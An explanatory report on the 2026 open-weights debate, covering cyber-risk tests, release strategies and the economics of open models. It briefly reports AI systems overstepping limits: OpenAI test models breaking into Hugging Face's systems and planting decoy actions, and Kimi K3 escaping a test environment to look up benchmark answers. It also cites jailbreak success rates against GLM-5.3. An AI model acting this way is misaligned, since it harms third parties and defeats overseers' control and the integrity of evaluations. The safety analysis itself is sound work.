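Access to a closed model is a much weaker substitute for an open release if someone wants to study the model's weights or train a competitor. Epoch's test suggests that someone who wants a lab's unpublished training method can't count on the lab's model to rediscover it either.

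The labs also get more out of their models than their customers can. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol running the post-training of another OpenAI model from a fairly vague prompt, with access to OpenAI's existing training tools. Customers can rent the same Sol that got 15% in Epoch's test, but not those tools. Moonshot has published some of its own training software, so a developer with a closed agent can at least start from that.

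## The Hugging Face breach and the open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open-weight models. Closed models then refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so the company used an open-weight model. By the end of the month, many of the largest technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic had publicly explained where it disagreed.

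### Investigating with an open model

The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had to use it to work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. Much of the log consisted of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's.

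Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company. The intruder had faced fewer obstacles because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

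GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it complies with risky requests, which worries safety researchers. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it a set of risky tasks in hacking and biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 would have complied just as readily for an attacker who downloaded it.

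It was also some way behind the best models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The episode is therefore good evidence that defenders need a capable model of their own, but weaker evidence that they need the most capable one.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Such programmes can prevent refusals for organisations that join before an attack, but those organisations still have to send the evidence to another company, which can end their access.

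### What Hugging Face asked for

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, proposed a settlement instead of suing OpenAI. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the traces, the full records of what its agents did, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences using both open and closed models.

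By late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. It had promised a technical report and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Outsiders would learn more from the traces, because they could check those findings themselves. But the traces might give competitors a detailed picture of OpenAI's unreleased model.

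Delangue called the breach the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. Some security researchers instead blamed human error, because OpenAI had apparently failed to isolate its test properly. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI would owe much less in that case, perhaps only an apology. That seems doubtful because companies usually owe more for damage they cause through carelessness. But they owe it to the victim, and Delangue wanted the computing power for a much larger group.

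### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The breach gave the letter's supporters a vivid example, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the launch of Kimi K3. US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter doesn't mention China.

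The 25 companies that signed on the first day included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. Anthropic had not signed by Monday 27 July, and still had not on 3 August, when Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

OpenAI's signature was a surprise. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed the two companies on the same side. But signing committed OpenAI to very little, since none of the signatories promises to release anything. The letter instead asks the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

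The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve and test models, but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. OpenAI could agree with this and still forbid its customers from training competing models on its output.

Much of the letter is about competition and control. Startups and public institutions can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for the best closed model only when they need it. They can also keep whatever they build if they change suppliers. The letter also treats concentration as a safety problem, because a few closed models create "single points of failure". The June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer is a fair example, though the damage was small.

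On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that wants governments to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its 37 members, according to The Next Web, included Hugging Face and Thinking Machines but not OpenAI. Nvidia argued that to respond quickly enough, defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own systems. It also said the world needs closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that both kinds run on. By early September it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported.

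### Why Anthropic did not sign

Amodei published Anthropic's position on the day the alliance launched. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that it agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. His main objection to releasing dangerous models was that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

If someone finds a way around the safeguards on a hosted model, the developer can fix them for every user at once and close the accounts of people who misused it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that developers permanently lose these options when they release a model's weights. They can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. AISI also has reasons to value open weights, because it depends on them for some of its safety research.

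Amodei thinks a ban on Chinese open-weight models would do little about misuse, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He considers open weights irrelevant to that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret for its army.

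Anthropic instead wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The tests would have to be global to work well. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

Testing open and closed models by the same rules may still be harder on the open ones. A closed developer can count its filters and monitoring as part of the safety case, while an open developer has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so its model must be acceptable without them. The stricter standard for open models reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also help Anthropic's business. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules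 protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, which should protect most startups and universities. The exemption wouldn't help a company with an open model near the frontier, and those are the releases people disagree about.

The next day, Amodei did sign a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's Pachocki. Senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore agree that AI development might need to slow down, even though the companies took different positions on the open-weights letter.

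### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. Z.ai had trained it to find software flaws by rewarding it for success. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also became better at exploiting those flaws than Z.ai had intended, and that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings.

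On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own and how easily people could get past its safeguards. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected defenders in April. Vonk (2026) explains in *Open weights, no brakes* that the assessment combined two standard tests with sessions run by Anthropic's researchers, all on isolated systems.

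GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on both tests. On one, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. On the other, it succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview and none for Claude Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.2. The small differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be chance. Four successes are not many, but Z.ai's own results also showed that GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks.

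Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but they never worked against Claude models with their usual safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

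Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was testing a competitor's model and defending its decision to withhold one of its own. But a separate CAISI assessment, published 12 days earlier, had also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at identifying flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Z.ai's success rates are much higher than Anthropic's, probably because the companies scored different things.

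Fasano and colleagues blamed much of the danger on lax safeguards. Better safeguards would probably have stopped some casual misuse, but Z.ai could not have matched the screening that Anthropic runs on its own servers. As with gpt-oss, skilled attackers could still have retrained the model not to refuse.

The study renewed the argument between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Vonk, who often argues for running models on one's own computer, acknowledged that nobody can take such a model away from its user, even if the user is a criminal. Both responses addressed what to conclude from the study without disputing its measurements.

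### Marginal risk on both sides

OpenAI had judged gpt-oss partly by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it made possible beyond what people could already do with other downloadable models. A full comparison would also include closed models that users can trick into helping them, and ordinary hacking software.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 helped attackers depends heavily on what one counts as already available. On Anthropic's test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 0, GLM-5.3 scored 4 and Mythos Preview scored 6. The release therefore gave attackers four more successes than GLM-5.2 did, but none beyond Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 is the fairer baseline for most attackers, who could not use Mythos Preview. A government with its own expert hackers would probably have gained less from either model.

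The baseline also changes with every release. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another open model of the same strength would add little risk, and Anthropic prevents less harm by keeping Mythos Preview closed. This doesn't make the original decision a mistake, because defenders had several months to use the model first.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. Hugging Face investigated its breach successfully with GLM-5.2, so a stronger open model would help in a similar case only where GLM-5.2 fell short. The benefit or harm of a new release depends on how much it adds to what defenders and attackers can already do with existing open models. Timing also matters, because attackers can use a new model before defenders have patched the flaws it finds.

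If attackers can already trick closed models, an open-weight model adds less risk. Anthropic's test suggests that simple tricks don't work on its models, but the workaround for Fable 5 that worried officials in June shows that its safeguards aren't perfect. The Hugging Face breach exposed a different weakness. No outsider had misused OpenAI's models, and keeping weights private doesn't prevent accidents in a developer's own tests. Open-weight models can cause such accidents too. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

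Concentration of power is much harder to include in this calculation. One more open model hardly reduces customers' dependence on a few companies, but having no good open models would greatly increase it. Judging releases one at a time can therefore miss a large benefit that builds up gradually, just as it can miss a large risk.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines, which makes the Inkling models, proposed a middle course in July. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends choosing the most open form of release that the evidence supports, then widening access as defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had suggested a similar approach in February, in which the level of openness depends on demonstrated safety.

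| Form of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Early use through an API | Selected defenders | Finding and fixing weaknesses |
| Fine-tuning on the company's servers | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail |
| Monitored use | The public | Learning how people misuse the model |
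| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Independent use and modification |

The company doesn't treat these as a fixed sequence, and a model may never reach the last row. Fine-tuning on the company's servers is a compromise, because customers can adapt the model to their own data while the company can still monitor them and end their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. Project Glasswing resembled the first row of the table, though Anthropic never promised to release Mythos Preview's weights later.

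Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small were well behind the frontier, so Thinking Machines mainly considered how much risk they would add. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained versions of both models to stop refusing harmful requests. In the tests, these versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. It says that being no more dangerous than existing models is important "but not sufficient".

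Thinking Machines has not yet made the hardest decisions in its proposal, which are what evidence would justify moving to the next stage and how to measure whether defences are ready. Without such rules, a company could keep a model in the monitored stage for years and still describe itself as moving towards openness, or hurry through the stages because a competitor had just released something similar. Thinking Machines says it plans to publish a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping.

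### Removing hacking material from training

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, particularly in biology, where those abilities may depend on facts from specific documents that developers can leave out of the training data. It considers this an open research question because a model that reasons well might work out some of the missing facts.

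Moonshot tried this with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. It removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot then compared how well this model and a similar version trained without these cuts could find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting.

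| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as K3. Without the cuts, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The cuts removed 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from better general programming, which is hard to separate from hacking because both require a detailed understanding of how software works. Z.ai had a related problem when training GLM-5.3 to find flaws also made it much better at exploiting them.

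K3.1 Pro still seems useful for ordinary work after the cuts. Constantin reports that it scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot would need to publish the uncut version's score on the same test to show how much coding ability was lost.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that means the frontier of open models, the cuts brought K3.1 Pro within the limit by taking it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. If the frontier includes closed models, the rule is much weaker, since it would allow a company to release a model only slightly less capable than the best closed one. Under either reading, the limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model.

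Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations to secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that solves 81% of the tasks is still useful to these organisations and to attackers. The scores don't show how cheaply someone with the weights could train the missing skills back in. OpenAI tried to find this out about gpt-oss before releasing it.

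## Why companies give away some things and keep others

Moonshot sells access to its Kimi models and also lets anyone download them. Anthropic keeps its weights private but gave away the protocol that connects its models to other software. Economic theory explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it.

### Making complements cheap

In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky tried to explain why large companies were paying people to write free software. He started with two textbook terms. A substitute is something people buy instead of a product, as they buy chicken when beef gets expensive. A complement is something they buy along with it. When flights to Miami get cheaper, hotels there gain because more visitors need rooms.

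Spolsky concluded that a company should try to turn its product's complements into commodities, meaning interchangeable goods that many sellers offer at close to cost. When Microsoft licensed an operating system to IBM, it kept the right to license the system to other computer makers. Those makers competed until PCs were cheap, and each PC needed an operating system. Sun Microsystems mistakenly did the opposite when it sold hardware but promoted the programming language Java, which made it easier for customers to run their programs on other companies' hardware.

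The table applies the argument to four kinds of AI business.

| Business | Mainly sells | Gains if this gets cheap | Loses if this gets cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker (Nvidia) | AI chips | Models | Rival chips |
| Cloud company (Amazon) | Rented computing | Models that run on its cloud | Hosting on other clouds |
| Advertising company (Meta) | Adverts | Models to build into its apps | Rival places to advertise |
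| Seller of model access (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Use of its models | Connectors, coding tools, secure open-source code | Models of similar quality |

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that benefits from open models. According to *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026), Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few powerful customers that could design their own chips. Selling to many companies that run open models would be safer. But the closed labs also buy enormous numbers of chips, so Nvidia doesn't want to ruin them.

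A free model helps every cloud company, including Amazon's competitors. This may be why Amazon released Ergo under a licence that makes other hosts share their revenue. The licence makes it cheaper for Amazon to offer Ergo on its own cloud than for competitors to offer it on theirs.

This explanation fits Meta less well, because nobody buys a language model together with an advert. Models are more like components of Meta's apps, and Meta saves money if outsiders help improve the models. Meta also gives up less than OpenAI would by releasing weights. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell models.

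A free model of similar quality is a substitute for the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but a weaker one can be a complement if customers use it for routine work and pay for the best model when they get stuck.

An explanation like this is easy to invent for any release after the fact. Spolsky admitted this about Netscape, which gave away its web browser and was supposed to profit from server software. Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing, and its programmers may have chosen a plan that suited the business by chance. A formal model is easier to test because it makes predictions.

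### When a company should open its model

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) presents such an economic model, with a technology firm, outside companies that make AI applications, and a free AI model that anyone can use. The firm owns a better AI model and a share of all the applications that could use one. In each period, the firm has two options.

- It can open its model permanently. It then earns money only from its own applications, but everyone who uses the model helps to improve it.
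- It can keep the model closed for another period and sell access. Only the firm's own work then improves the model, and outsiders who won't pay improve the free one instead.

Let q be the quality of the firm's model and r the quality of the free one. Π is the profit from the firm's own applications, and L is the income from selling access. The firm's work adds a to its model's quality each period. Outsiders would add b if the model were open, and otherwise they add c to the free model. The discount factor β shows how much a dollar next period is worth today, and Habibi's baseline is 0.9. Leaving out the firm's choices of price and computing power, the values of the two options are:

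V_open(q) = Π + β × V_open(q + a + b)

V_closed(q, r) = Π + L + β × the larger of V_open(q + a) and V_closed(q + a, r + c)

The firm opens its model when the value of opening it, V_open(q), exceeds the value of keeping it closed, V_closed(q, r). Opening adds b to the model's quality, while staying closed adds L to this period's income. Habibi proves that if the two options are equally valuable at some quality q*, the firm opens its model below q* and keeps it closed above. The larger the firm's lead over the free model, the more it can charge outsiders.

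The effect of the firm's share of applications is less obvious. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, all the applications together earn $1 billion a year. Opening the model would raise those earnings by up to 20%, in proportion to the share of applications that outsiders own, because outsiders do the extra work. Selling access instead would earn the firm $30 million, whatever its size.

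| Firm's share of applications | Its earnings from them | Increase from opening | Gain from opening | Income from selling access | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | 19% | $9.5 million | $30 million | Closed |
| 30% | $300 million | 14% | $42 million | $30 million | Open |
| 90% | $900 million | 2% | $18 million | $30 million | Closed |

The small firm has too few applications to benefit from a better model. The large firm has plenty, but few outsiders are left to help improve the model. Only the middle firm gains by opening its model, and it would stop gaining if the model became so good that outsiders would pay $50 million for access. In Habibi's full economic model, access income also changes with the firm's size, but firms are still most willing to open a model when they own a significant but not excessive share of the applications.

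Habibi also finds that a closed firm should set its price for access below the one that would earn it the most today. A high price drives customers to the free model, and their work then makes that model a stronger competitor.

Data on past releases broadly fit the model. For every additional 10 points by which a new model beat the best open one on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers. Habibi also compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with 4,800 programmers outside AI before and after Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. The researchers' GitHub activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period. OpenAI launched GPT-4 three weeks after Llama, so the smaller estimates, which stop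 before then, are safer. Habibi doesn't claim to have proved that Llama caused the increase.

### Long-term gains from openness

The weakest assumption in this theory is that outsiders improve an open model by using it. A Linux user who fixes a bug can send the fix to the maintainers, but fine-tuning Llama produces a different model, which benefits Meta only if it can learn something from it for the next Llama.

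Jamison and Yu (2026) at the University of Florida tried to measure that benefit in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its weights, licence and data, and counted how many developers had built on the model each month.

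By one estimate, the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. The other benefits came later, through better models. An additional hundred developers building on a model was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large increase, since the typical model in the data scored 0.17. Qwen was the only major owner with a clear short-term gain, which makes sense because its parent company, Alibaba, has a cloud business.

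I would not rely on the "less than half" estimate, although it is plausible that companies open models for later benefits. The link between developers and later quality rests on 62 pairs of models and is only weakly significant. Jamison and Yu also couldn't observe the costs of openness, so they inferred them from the companies' choices. To do this, they assumed that each new developer was worth 2.5 units to the model's owner, but later estimated the same value at 0.03. When they fed the new estimate back into the calculation, the results were unstable. The long-term figure could also reflect motives that the calculation leaves out, such as recruitment.

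### How well the theory fits the cases

MCP and AGENTS.md are clear examples of complements. Anthropic and OpenAI gain when models become easier to connect to something useful, and neither company was selling connectors.

The help for maintainers fits fairly well too. The labs depend on open-source code, so they benefit when somebody secures it. Companies that contribute nothing also benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Joint grants through the Linux Foundation reduce this problem by sharing the cost. Anthropic probably also had other motives for its much larger commitment to Project Glasswing, such as winning large customers and concern about what attackers would do with similar models.

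Meta behaves much as Habibi would predict. It owns many applications, and it released Muse Spark Open while keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed. But two free Chinese models already ranked above Muse Spark Open. In Habibi's model, releasing something worse than the best free model achieves nothing, because nobody switches to it. Meta's release makes more sense if many customers won't use Chinese models, because Muse Spark Open would then have competed mainly with the best downloadable American model.

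OpenAI's gpt-oss is harder to explain because OpenAI makes money mainly by selling access to its models, and gpt-oss performed nearly as well as one it was still selling. Launching GPT-5 two days later limited the damage, but the firm in Habibi's analysis has only one model and can't do that. Reputation may have mattered more than revenue. Habibi mentions earlier research on companies that open their software to show technical skill or set a standard.

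Publicity is also the most likely commercial reason for publishing the mathematical proofs. OpenAI could hardly have charged much for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but publishing it showed customers, investors and possible recruits what its model could do without revealing how the company had trained it.

Moonshot fits worst of all. It is a small company that sells access and owns few applications, so it should have kept Kimi K3 closed. But Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, thinks Moonshot is badly short of computing power, and a company that can't serve every customer loses fewer sales when others host its model. K3's licence also gives Moonshot a chance to charge the larger hosts. Moonshot still earns money by selling access to K3 itself, although Habibi assumes that an open model earns nothing from outsiders.

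Anthropic's beliefs and commercial interests both favor keeping its weights private. Amodei opposes releasing dangerous weights, and a company that sells access to its models would want to keep the weights private anyway. A better test of its motives would be an old model that no longer earned money and was weaker than models people can already download. Releasing it would lose the company few sales and add little risk, although it might still reveal something about the company's methods.

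Habibi finds that a stronger open-source community helps a firm with a small lead but hurts one with a large lead. A firm with a large lead therefore has a reason to lobby for limits on open models. Its safety arguments may still be right, but this incentive is a good reason to examine them carefully.

Most companies probably have several motives at once. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) classifies the various commercial incentives behind 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation.

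### Do open weights slow down the frontier?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that good open models discourage companies from building better ones. On 17 July 2026, just after Moonshot launched K3, Ball wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist". cloudmagazin (2026) explains that Ball thinks open models spread existing abilities about as fast as closed ones do, but slow progress at the frontier by making it harder to earn back the cost of training.

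Ball had described the underlying business problem in June, before joining OpenAI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that labs have only a few months after each release to make their money before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

Suppose that a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $800 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. If the free model takes six months to arrive, the lab earns $4.8 billion and can pay for the next model. If it takes three months, the lab earns $2.4 billion and loses money. Investors who expect the second outcome won't fund the model. These numbers are invented, but the logic is sound as long as customers switch to the free model or demand lower prices.

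Many organisations haven't switched to open models so far. MIT Sloan quotes the economist Frank Nagle as saying that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for a slightly better model, which implies that many are doing so. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes coding agents as the first huge market in which customers keep paying a large premium for better AI. He expects the labs to protect that premium by delaying API access to their best models, partly to prevent distillation.

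Patience argues, however, that open models can limit what the labs charge without winning much of the market, because buyers can threaten to switch to them. A low market share for open models is therefore weak evidence against Ball.

A better answer, from Lambert, is that open models aren't yet cheap enough to do closed labs much damage. Chips are scarce, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic buy so many, so companies that host open models have little need to undercut each other. If hosts also charge much more than their costs, open models are far from being a commodity. Lambert thinks closed labs would win under these conditions because they operate on a larger scale and can design their models, data centres and chips to work together.

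Closed labs also compete with each other, and a ban on open weights would not end that competition. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that users will get most of the benefit of AI because the leading models are so similar. Even before K3 existed, Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of 5%.

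Competition from open models could increase investment, because a lab with a free model close behind its own has to keep improving or lower its prices. Outsiders can also build on open models, as they did with Llama, and some of what they discover helps the closed labs.

### Why the comparison with Linux is weak

Investment in commercial software has continued through decades of competition from free software. But training a model costs far more than writing an ordinary program, and the cost is harder to share. Although thousands of people can build an operating system one fix at a time, somebody has to pay for a very large training run before there is a frontier model to improve. Habibi similarly distinguishes between base models, which few organisations can afford to contribute, and datasets, training methods and fine-tuned versions, which many can.

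Habibi's theory also gives Ball some support. In it, both small and large firms find it worthwhile to develop a better model when free models are poor, but only large firms do as free models improve. But this result comes partly from Habibi's assumption that a new model costs more to develop when the best free one is better.

An article in Forward Future argues that companies with valuable data or loyal customers may profit more from AI than the labs do, because models are easy to learn from and hard to protect. It compares the labs to railway companies, whose tracks helped other businesses get rich. The retailer Sears, for example, increased its annual sales from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Companies that profit from AI in this way would have a reason to pay for better models, but each might prefer to let the others pay.

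The most useful evidence would be the labs' profit margins on different kinds of work before and after K3. If Ball is right, margins should have fallen most on tasks that K3 does well, and labs should later have cut their training plans. Falling prices alone would not be enough evidence, because running a model also gets cheaper over time. The chip shortage may be protecting margins now, so a study of 2026 could find no effect even if Ball turns out to be right once chips are plentiful.

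Ball works for OpenAI, which would benefit from weaker open competitors. But OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights about a week after Ball's post, so the post is weak evidence of the company's official position. Ball's conclusion also doesn't settle what governments should do, because people who want AI development to slow down could accept it and support open weights for that reason.

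### Who pays if Nvidia stops?

Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 showed how much open models in the United States depend on a few companies. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion. Lambert calls open models one of Huang's more ambitious bets and expects the funding to "very likely dry up" as Nvidia concentrates on keeping its main business stable.

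Nvidia has the same financial interest in cheap models as it did before Huang left. If it keeps spending on open models, the complement argument will look stronger. If it stops, Huang's personal belief in them probably mattered more than that argument implies. It is too early to tell after only a few weeks.

Other companies that sell something alongside a model could replace part of the money. Amazon released Ergo after Huang had resigned, and Meta still has its apps. These companies can also quickly change their minds about releasing weights, as Meta did when it launched the first Muse Spark with closed weights.

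Money could also come from customers. Lambert thinks open-model companies have found a promising business in helping firms train and own a model adapted to their work, but nobody knows how large that market is. Licences that charge hosting companies could also help, though they make the models less open.

Governments can fund open models without needing a profit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. That is more than Meta, OpenAI or Moonshot has released with its models. In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, economists including Susan Athey, David Autor and Christian Catalini urge governments and companies to promote open-source AI, which they expect to bring large economic benefits at very low cost.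 The cost is very low for most open-source software, but not for a frontier training run.

Money may not be enough. Patel argues that the main shortage is talent, because most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread across a hundred start-ups. Google DeepMind and Meta have at times fallen behind Chinese labs despite spending more. Lambert thinks the only lasting solution is an American developer of open models that can compete at the frontier, and considers Thinking Machines a candidate.

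Less ambitious models need much less support. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants on a farmer's phone without an internet connection. A foundation or a small government could probably pay for a training run like gpt-oss's, but not for a new Kimi K3 every few months.

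## How quickly capability passes from closed labs to everyone else

About three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot released a stronger open-weight model, which also trailed the best closed models. The usual measure of this delay is the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months.

### Counting the days

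Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro goes like this:

1. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index.
2. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Claude Fable 5.1, on about 1 September 2026.
3. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.
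4. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.

Moonshot had launched the model 12 days before it released the weights, so people who only wanted to use it waited about 52 days.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases one, whatever the closed labs release in the meantime. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 368, well above K3.1 Pro, but the lag still grew by only one day that day.

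Release-day figures therefore show each open model's lag at its smallest. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open model passed K3 on the index in between, the lag grew to 195 days, averaging about 145 over that period, before K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64. The other releases Raschka lists ranged from 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 (Amazon's Ergo).

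### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI measured the lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so its average of four months includes the waits between releases. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch also allows for uncertainty in the scores by recalculating its index many times on resampled test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats an earlier closed leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this generous rule, Kimi K2.6 might count as having caught up with Google's older Gemini 3 Pro. K2.6 scored 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

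Mozilla used METR's data on task length to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR measures the longest task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one should handle tasks of about seven hours.

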